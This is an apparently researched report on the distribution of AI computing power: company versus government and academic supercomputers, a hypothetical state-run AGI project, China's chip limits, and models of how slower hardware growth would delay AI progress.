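Weapons laboratories belong to the Energy Department, and their supercomputers are not part of the armed forces' AI budgets. The armed forces buy hardware through the Defense Department, and one recent example is much smaller than El Capitan. In July 2026, the Naval Postgraduate School in California launched an Nvidia DGX GB300 for weather modeling, cybersecurity, and research on oceans and military operations, according to *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer* (Edwards, 2026). One rack of that model holds 72 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 180 H100s. El Capitan has about 240 times as much computing power as one rack.

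The armed forces can rent computing power or buy finished AI services from companies, so a school's machine is a poor measure of the computing power they can use. Total spending on military AI is also a poor measure, because it can include drones, software and staff.

### How companies overtook governments

Pilz and colleagues assembled the best public record of who owns AI supercomputers. They searched company announcements, news reports and TOP500 entries, and found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. They counted a system only if it used AI chips, stood on one campus and, when it started running, had at least 1 percent of the leading machine's speed.

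To measure growth, they used the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began work.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 2.5-fold | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hardware cost after inflation | 1.9-fold | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 1.6 to 2.2 |

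If cost grows 1.9-fold a year and speed 2.5-fold, speed per dollar grows only 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending then accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in speed. For the weapons laboratories, spending accounted for less than 10 percent of the growth between Blue Pacific and El Capitan. In June 2019, the leading machine was Oak Ridge's Summit, which had cost about $200 million. Less than six years later, the leading machine was Colossus, which cost 35 times as much.

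The computing power of companies' leading machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them grew 1.4-fold a year. Companies' share of all the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to 15. The two sectors owned the rest jointly. The ratio of company to public computing power therefore grew eightfold in about six years, which is also 1.4-fold a year.

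The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the computing power that fits its definition, and the gaps are uneven. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. The researchers warn that adding a single system could noticeably change the overall distribution, but they consider the shift from public to private ownership too large to be an artifact.

The companies' true share is, if anything, higher than 80 percent, because governments publish much more about their machines than companies do. If the dataset included every public machine but only a seventh of the companies' computing power, it would cover 17 percent of the total, which fits the researchers' estimate of its coverage. The companies' true share would then be about 97 percent.

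The gap has widened further since the data ended. El Capitan still led the low-precision test in June 2026, but it had less than 3 percent of the computing power that Colossus 2 has now. If the gap had grown only 1.4-fold a year since March 2025, El Capitan would have about 12 percent of the leading company machine's computing power.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to what the machines are used for. Summit served many fields of science. Companies found that AI models could earn money, which paid for larger machines and better models. Governments usually build a few systems for research, while a large technology company may build dozens because it also serves millions of users.

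### What universities and national centers have

AI researchers once had expensive machines too. Bostrom quotes Moravec on how their budgets shrank. Defense money gave them access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. By the 1990s, many used personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars.

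Computers became cheaper about as fast as AI researchers' hardware budgets shrank, so for decades the researchers' machines stayed at about one million instructions per second. By 1997, a personal computer could execute more than 100 million instructions per second. ASCI Red was still about 18,000 times as fast, although an instruction and a floating-point operation are not quite the same amount of work.

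TOP500 does not give chip counts for most public machines, but readers can work them out from the number of cores (separate processing units). Many recent European systems use Nvidia's GH200, which has about the same computing power as an H100 and counts as 204 cores, 72 in its processor and 132 in its AI chip. Germany's JUPITER, the largest public research machine in Europe, lists 4,801,344 cores, so it has about 23,500 GH200s. Switzerland's Alps has 10,400.

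University machines are much smaller. Five of the ten most energy-efficient systems on the June 2026 list belong to universities or university computing centers in France, Germany and Britain, and have 64 to 576 AI chips each. The smallest, KAIROS in Toulouse, ranks 446th in the world for speed with only 64 chips, so most universities probably own no machine that would make the list.

The table compares individual machines from the three groups. The last column shows how long each machine would take to train a model with as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP) if it did nothing else and ran at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. These estimates don't account for memory and network limits.

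| Machine | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus (March 2025) | xAI | 200,000 | 300 | 4.5 months |
| El Capitan | weapons laboratory, US | 44,000 | 30 | 1.7 years |
| JUPITER | national center, Germany | 23,500 | 16 | 3.2 years |
| Alps | national center, Switzerland | 10,400 | 7 | 7 years |
| Capella | Dresden University of Technology | 576 | 0.4 | 130 years |
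| KAIROS | University of Toulouse and CNRS | 64 | 0.05 | 1,160 years |

Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, would need 18 days. It is about 23,000 times as powerful as KAIROS, so the ratio between the largest company machine and a small university machine is about the same as that between ASCI Red and a personal computer in 1997. The gap is wider for each researcher, because a personal computer could have a single user and KAIROS has many. National centers narrow the gap a great deal, but they also divide their machines among many fields. If a thousand researchers shared Alps equally, each would have about ten chips.

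Governments have set up programs to give academics more computing power. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which offers time on public machines and on hardware that companies donate. Britain built Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. Its first phase had 168 chips, and the complete machine has 5,448. The European Union's supercomputing program, EuroHPC, is responsible for JUPITER and other large machines, including LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. All of these are small compared with OpenAI's computing power for research and training, which was about half of its total and equal to 36 JUPITERs at the end of 2025.

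Academics can also rent chips from cloud companies, so they can use more computing power than they own. But Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, costs more than most academics can afford. They cite an estimate that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023. Smaller budgets also change which questions researchers study.

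### How large a state-run project could be

A government could overtake the companies if it treated AI as a national emergency. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power such a program could assemble if politicians and investors fully supported it.

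At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in a year, which would be $122 billion today. NASA's spending at the peak of the Apollo program was 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo level, with 80 percent of the money going to hardware. In the first year, a dollar would buy 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and price-performance would improve 1.3-fold a year:

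speed bought = 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

That is the 16-bit speed of about 17 million H100s. Using 8-bit numbers would double the speed, and training for 100 days at 40 percent of that peak would give 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

They made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to US buyers and assuming that the government took control of nearly all the hardware. This gave 27 million H100-equivalents and, by their calculation, a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The result is closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP under the first estimate's assumptions about speed and duration. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote and about 200 times GPT-6 Astra's.

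Their power estimate looks much too low. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, which newly planned gas plants could supply. Their notes assume a utilization of 0.4, and the total is near 7.4 only if each chip draws 40 percent of its full power. But a chip running at 40 percent of its peak arithmetic speed still draws most of its full power, partly because moving data takes so much energy. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts. It could still get that much by taking over existing data centers, though supplying it all at one site would be far harder. On the present trend, US capacity for AI could reach nearly 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

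The estimate of available chips, however, now looks low. If the present trend continues, chip makers will have sold about 125 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, and the project would need just over a fifth of them.

Money would give the government less of an advantage than it did in the 1940s or 1960s. The four largest buyers plan to spend three times the Apollo figure in 2026 alone. As long as memory is scarce, extra government spending would mostly raise prices and take chips from other buyers. The government's main advantage would be its power to combine hardware that rival companies now use separately. Berg and Ho estimate that combining it would, on its own, give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring large training runs forward by about a year.

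Berg and Ho also list reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might lead a government to start such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also need time for trial runs before they scale up a training method, however many chips they have. A 100-day run would have to start by late September 2027 to finish by the end of that year. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is about 4 percent of what a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would spend in one year.

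## What a small hardware budget does to AI research

Moravec (1998) blamed small hardware budgets for thirty years of slow progress in AI in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the machines running AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). For example, the PDP-10 of the 1970s and the Sun-3 workstation of the mid-1980s were about equally fast.

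Funding fell while the number of machines grew. According to the caption of Moravec's (1998) chart *The big freeze*, spreading less money over more machines absorbed all the gains in computer efficiency. More researchers got computers, but these were rarely faster than the earlier ones.

Moravec's accounts differ on how far budgets fell. In the passage Bostrom quotes, the price of AI researchers' machines fell a thousandfold, from $10 million to $10,000. In Moravec's 1998 essay, researchers in the 1960s used medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars, which makes the fall a few hundredfold.

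From 1990 the computing power available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognize speech. Bostrom concluded that AI's early failures were no argument against its later success, because the shortage of computing power that caused them had ended.

### Whether slow computers caused the stagnation

Moravec's best evidence is computer chess. Chess brought publicity, so computer companies lent the programmers their fastest machines, and chess programs improved steadily while the rest of AI stalled. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, whose special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, beat the world champion.

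John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, disagreed. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

The economist Robin Hanson raised another objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech recognition because they knew those fields needed fast computers. They had chosen problems that they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, meaning facts that someone had to enter into the program. Progress in chess is therefore weak evidence about whether faster machines would have helped with those problems.

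Later results support Moravec's view on programs that learn from data. AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. At one million operations a second, that would have taken about 16,000 years. If AI groups had still had $10 million for a machine in 1990, and had paid the $1,000 per MIPS that a cheap personal computer cost, they could have trained it in about 19 months. But they would also have needed a huge collection of labeled photographs that didn't yet exist, so Hanson was partly right too. McCarthy's view has held up worst, since nobody has come close to human-level performance on a 1-MIPS machine.

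Hanson also asked whether funders should have given all the hardware to a few researchers and dismissed the rest. Moravec replied that giving 1 percent of AI sites everyone's equipment would have raised their computing power a hundredfold, "about a seven year advantage". But he thought ten researchers with $10 million machines could not do enough trial and error to replace a thousand researchers with workstations, because discoveries depend partly on luck.

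### How long a small group has to wait

Moravec's seven years follow from a general formula for the access lag, the time until a small budget buys what a large budget buys today:

years = ln(budget ratio) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

The number of years by which a small budget lags a large one is ln(budget ratio) ÷ ln(yearly improvement). The budget ratio is the large budget divided by the small one, and the yearly improvement is the factor by which the computing power a dollar buys grows each year. If the ratio is 100 and computing power per dollar doubles every year, the lag is ln 100 ÷ ln 2, or about 6.6 years.

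Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run and a university group has $100,000, a thousandth as much. If only price-performance improves, at 49 percent a year, the group would have to wait about 17 years to match that run. If algorithms also get three times as efficient every year, the combined improvement is a factor of 1.49 × 3 = 4.47 a year, and the wait is under five years.

| Budget ratio | Lag with better hardware only (years) | Lag with better hardware and algorithms (years) |
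|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 23.1 | 6.2 |

Each tenfold increase in the budget ratio adds the same number of years to the wait, so even a rough guess at the ratio gives a useful estimate. The wait depends much more on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Cotra's assumed rate of 30 percent a year, the group with $100,000 would wait more than ten years.

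Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get machines as fast as the best supercomputers. At his doubling times of 18 and 12 months, computing power doubles 6.7 or 10 times in ten years, so the best supercomputers would cost about 100 to 1,000 times what the researchers could spend. The supercomputer ASCI Red cost $55 million, so he was in effect assuming that a leading AI group could spend between $55,000 and $550,000 on a computer.

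The formula gives the wait for a fixed result, but the leading companies keep advancing during that wait. If the company in the example keeps spending $100 million per run, the university group stays 4.6 years behind. If the company instead raises its training compute fivefold a year, its runs will cost about $27 billion by the time the group can repeat the first one, and the budget ratio will have risen from 1,000 to about 270,000. If training compute grows at the recent, slower pace of 1.7-fold a year, the ratio will reach only about 1,800.

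Small groups may also wait longer than the formula suggests. They can use better algorithms only if somebody publishes them, and they usually pay more for each operation than a company that buys chips by the thousand.

### What academics can train

Academic AI researchers typically have modest hardware. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 of them at 35 institutions. A typical researcher could use one to eight AI chips for days at a time, and better-equipped researchers could use them for weeks. About 85 percent had no budget for renting cloud computers. For long projects, renting costs more than buying. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so researchers unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to answer.

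Khandelwal and colleagues then timed a few training steps for several well-known models on such hardware and calculated how long full training would take. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 chips. Four A100s would need 41 days with ordinary settings, or 18 with the best combination of memory-saving and speed-up techniques. That improvement is equivalent to about two years of progress in price-performance, and it requires only some engineering time.

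Larger models are still impractical for most groups to train. Training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 77 days on eight A100s. Comparing five training methods would take more than a year on the same GPUs. Only 17 percent of the researchers surveyed did any pretraining, and their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Everyone's research can suffer when few groups can afford controlled experiments. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers first credited its success mainly to its training objective. About three years later, more careful comparisons showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

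### Which topics academics leave

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) gave this problem its usual name, the "compute divide", in *The De-democratization of AI*. They examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large companies and elite universities had increased their share since deep learning took off in 2012.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that academics have largely stopped building the biggest models. In 2022, teams made up only of company researchers trained about 81 percent of the notable models in the top quarter for compute. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone built 16 and academics alone built one. Industry's share has kept rising. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it at 90 percent of notable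 models in 2024.

Besiroglu and colleagues also studied 25 subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Where terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10 percent more common in abstracts, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.7 percent, and by 2.8 percent in language modeling. This may be because academics leave fields that become expensive, or because companies move into fields that look profitable and bring their hardware with them.

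Academics still study large models, though. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Academics led about 4,850 of them and company researchers about 1,425. Only 13 percent of the papers were about pretraining. Almost half dealt with inference and 36 percent with adapting a finished model, both of which need far less hardware. Accepted papers reported a median of four chips.

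That median is probably too low. Only about one paper in six gave the number of chips, and in a survey of authors, 46 percent said they used more than their paper stated, often for experiments they left out. Even so, most of these projects were thousands of times smaller than a frontier training run.

Academics can do this work because companies let anyone download some of their models. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and the number of papers on BERT-type models at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. If companies stopped releasing such models, academics would lose much of what they now study. They also have fewer chances to work with the companies directly. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that academics and company researchers write papers together less often than one would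 expect from the number of papers each group produces.

### Whether more hardware makes better research

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and extracted the hardware reported in them. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20 percent of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the reported computing speed, but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic and year, ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

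These figures cover only published papers. They leave out ideas that groups gave up because they had too few chips, as well as work that companies keep secret. The comparison therefore shows that researchers with little hardware can choose projects that suit it and do them well, but not how much they would gain from having more.

Computing speed is also growing at different rates at universities and companies. In the papers that Chen and colleagues studied, the median reported speed rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or about 1.7-fold a year. The speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, so the ratio of their speed to the median in the papers grew about sevenfold over five years.

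Scientists in other fields also fall behind. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists typically use AI models three to six years old. In 2015 scientists used models larger than the average new one, but in 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model they adopted. Cost is one plausible reason, and habit is another, since an older, smaller model is often good enough for sorting microscope images.

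### Safety and interpretability

AI safety research includes some of the least expensive work in the field and some of the most expensive. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can be done on a small budget. Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. *SAFER* (2025) applied this method to models that score answers for safety, and the autoencoder work took about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) took about 120 hours on one A100, or would take about 30 hours on four.

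A small hardware budget limits the size of the models researchers can study. *SAFER* used only small models for lack of computing power, and it leaves open whether its results hold for larger ones. Training models to behave safely costs more, and so does testing the strongest models.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, covering 2020 to early 2025. The universities wrote about twice as many as the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities. The companies' lead in citations came mostly from work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and on testing. Research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic.

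Hardware explains only part of this division. Testing a model for bias is cheap, so companies could easily do it. Strauss and colleagues think companies have commercial reasons to study some risks and neglect others. Companies also have records of how people use their products, which a university couldn't get by buying more hardware.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that, across all authors, interpretability and related work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while work on attacking and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, a mostly mathematical field that needs almost no hardware, fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent. If the cost of hardware had driven these changes, agent foundations should have declined the least. Researchers more likely followed the public's interest in chatbots. The 2020 percentages are unreliable, because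 they appear to come from only 34 papers.

### Whether small models catch up

A group with a fixed budget still gets better results every year, because chips and algorithms improve. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) worked out when such a group catches up with one that keeps raising its budget. They found that the answer depends on how performance is measured.

The gap between the richer and poorer groups always closes eventually if the measure has a maximum. A test score, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent, so the richer group gets close to the maximum first and then has little left to gain, while the poorer group keeps improving. The gap may last or grow if the measure has no maximum, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate.

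The two kinds of measure can describe the same models. Suppose a task of *n* steps succeeds only if every step does, and each step fails with a small probability *ε*. The longest task that a model completes with probability *q* then has about

*n* = −ln *q* ÷ *ε*

steps. Halving the error rate doubles the time horizon. On one standard estimate that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

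Two hypothetical developers start with equally good models, which fail 20 percent of a set of tasks. Both developers' algorithms get three times as efficient every year. One developer has a fixed budget, so its computing power grows only with price-performance, 1.49-fold a year. The other developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, at the same rate as the world's chip sales.

| Years later | Failure rate, fixed budget | Failure rate, growing budget | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of time horizons |
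|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.20% | 0.04% | 0.16 | 4.9 |

After twenty years, the developer with the fixed budget has almost caught up with its rival on the test, but the rival's model can complete tasks five times as long. A customer who checks the work every hour would hardly notice the difference, while one who wants to hand over a month's work would pay for the better model.

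Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap phone now beats the world chess champion, so it is as good as a larger computer for that purpose. But the larger computer still beats the phone. Research is often like a contest between the two machines, because the first group to make a discovery gets most of the credit, even if others could make it a year later.

The argument also assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. If the leading companies keep their methods secret, small groups will improve more slowly. As long as some progress reaches them, they will still catch up on measures with a maximum, but this could take decades.

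### China's hardware limit

China is the largest test of how well AI researchers do with less hardware. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and since the end of 2024 it has also restricted high-bandwidth memory. The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China with a 25 percent surcharge but kept the faster Blackwell chips restricted, according to Introl's *OpenAI's $7 Billion Australia Push*.

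The size of the resulting gap is uncertain. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China 15 percent, a ratio of nearly five. It also cites the research organization RAND, which thinks the American lead in high-performance clusters could be up to tenfold. China reported 788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16 bits for June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. OpenAI alone had about twice that at the end of the year. But 15 percent of all the chips sold by then would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, so the Chinese figure probably leaves out many machines.

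Huawei designs the Ascend chips that many Chinese developers use instead of Nvidia's. Its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how far behind the company is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the site had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but the newer estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 lowers that figure to about 5 percent.

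That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with about 1.2 kilowatts including cooling for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra training run. China can make up for inefficient chips by building more power stations, but it also has to make more chips to get the same computing power. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, growing about 1.5-fold a year, well below the worldwide rate.

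Horinger may not be China's largest site for long. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* reports that by August 2026 Z.ai, a Chinese developer on a US blacklist, had switched on part of a site that uses only Chinese chips. The article cites a Bloomberg report with a single unnamed source. At Horinger's efficiency, the full gigawatt would support at most about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a third as many as Colossus 2 has. Chinese developers may also rent chips in other countries, which a count of Chinese data centers would not include.

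### How small the gap in models is

Chinese developers are close behind despite having much less hardware. They make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index.

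The access-lag formula predicts a longer gap. Chinese budgets are growing too, so the yearly improvement has to include growth in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the yearly improvement is 15-fold. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute would then be about 7 months behind, and one with a tenth about 10 months. If training compute grows only 1.7-fold a year, as the record recently has, the lags are about 12 and 17 months. A three-month lag would imply that the leaders use at most twice as much compute.

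The tests may be part of the explanation, because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private gap is about what the formula predicts. In October, Epoch AI also found a larger gap of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity.

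Chinese developers also benefit indirectly from American hardware. They can train a model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation). bayesiansapien's *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026* (2026), a summary of a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, lists distillation and a slightly stronger focus on benchmarks among the reasons Chinese developers score so well. A developer behind the leader also avoids many failed experiments, because the leader has already shown what works. These advantages help it get close to the leader but are much less useful for getting ahead.

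The comparison uses release dates, so it can understate the leaders' advantage. If an American company tests a model for three months before releasing it and a Chinese developer releases its own immediately, the real gap is three months longer than the measured one.

A hardware shortage may also matter less for the final training run than for other work. At 40 percent of its peak speed, Horinger could, in about 11 months, perform as many operations as GPT-6 Astra's training required. Z.ai's site would need about two months if it reached 480,000 H100-equivalents. China therefore has enough hardware for a few very large runs but much less for experiments and for serving users, neither of which is measured by a benchmark score.

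Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon is one of the largest buyers of AI hardware, so a shortage of chips can hardly explain Ergo's lag. Developers evidently differ greatly in how well they use their hardware and how much of it they give to open models. Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue from AI to keep investing.

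The small gap is therefore weak evidence that hardware does not matter. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese models also kept up on private tests and long tasks, or if the gap stayed small after American companies found a way to prevent distillation. Fogelson and colleagues argue that when a fixed level of ability is enough, as it may be for helping a novice make a dangerous substance, export controls can only delay a rival. When the ability to do longer or harder tasks always brings a further advantage, the controls could preserve a lead for as long as the difference in computing power keeps growing.

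## Working out what slower hardware growth does to AI timelines

Shortages of memory, electricity and money will probably slow the growth of AI hardware within ten years. How much this delays AI depends on how developers turn hardware into progress, and on whether AI systems that do research can make up for the slower growth.

### Larger training runs and more experiments

Developers use hardware to improve AI in two ways. They train larger models, which do better even if the methods stay the same. They also run experiments to find better algorithms, which make every later training run more productive.

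Experiments use far more hardware than final training runs. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI to estimate that training takes a tenth of a developer's total compute for research and training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fits that estimate. If its run took 109 days on the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, it used as much compute as 75,000 H100s provide in a year. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and used about half for research and training, so the run took about 9 percent of a year's compute for those two uses. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI added chips during 2026.

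Developers could keep enlarging their training runs for a while after hardware stopped growing, by taking chips away from experiments. If the largest run starts with a tenth of a developer's chips, later runs can grow fivefold a year for about 17 months before one needs them all. Algorithmic progress would slow with fewer chips for experiments, so a forecaster who watches only the largest runs could miss the start of a slowdown.

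### How fast algorithms improve

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Parker Whitfill, Tom Cunningham and seven other economists, estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, uses threefold a year as a conservative figure and cites a newer estimate of sixfold. It multiplies the threefold rate by 1.5 for cheaper computing and 2.5 for growing investment, then rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year.

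Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate 3.5-fold a year, but their 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 37. Unlike most older estimates, theirs includes improvements in the later stages of training, after a model has learned to predict text.

Prices have fallen even faster. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. But cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for part of the drop, and repeating a result at lower cost is easier than reaching it first.

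If compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years when algorithmic progress is 2.5-fold a year, the lowest of these rates, and in a little over two years when it is sixfold. This modest difference affects the forecast much less than whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if developers had fewer new chips for experiments.

### A model that ties progress to hardware

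Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume they would not. Their model predicts the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of software task that an AI model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this length by how long skilled people take to do the task. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew exponentially at nearly the same rate over roughly the same period.

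In the model, the horizon is some function *F* of effective compute, with *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *C* for training compute:

horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

improvement in *A* per year ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

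growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

If *A*^β grows more slowly than *E*^λ, this ratio rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If *A*^β grows faster, progress slows down. The two therefore end up growing at the same pace, which means that

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

The authors calculate that this adjustment takes only months at present growth rates. They use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so if experiment compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve 4^0.95 ≈ 3.7-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold rate they measured separately.

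The last step needs the sensitivity of the horizon to effective compute, *s*. If *s* is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.5 percent. Growth in effective compute is growth in *C* plus growth in *A*, so

growth rate of horizon = *s* × (growth rate of *C* + (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*)

If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate, and this becomes

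growth rate of horizon = *s* × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so *s* must have been constant too. If *s* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth, not 2.5-fold.

For example, a tenfold longer horizon takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at seven months each. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes fourteen months and the wait is 46 months, or nearly four years.

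### The test on Llama and Qwen

The paper checks whether *s* is constant by comparing models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. It uses two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It measures the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimates the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks.

On a logarithmic scale, horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four powers of ten. A single slope for both families accounted for 91 percent of the variation within them. Correcting for models trained on too much or too little text for their size raised this to 95 percent.

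The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. Combined with the estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, this slope predicts that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months when compute grows fourfold a year. That is close to the measured seven months, although the calculation does not use the measured trend.

Still, two families of models are weak evidence, and the largest models fell somewhat below the line. On these figures, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much training compute. On the estimate that Fogelson and colleagues use, doubling the horizon by halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much. Researchers do not yet know how much more training compute longer tasks require.

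### How large the delay would be

For their forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030. Projected spending follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that spending keeps growing at the slower rate after 2030, while the price of computing keeps falling as before.

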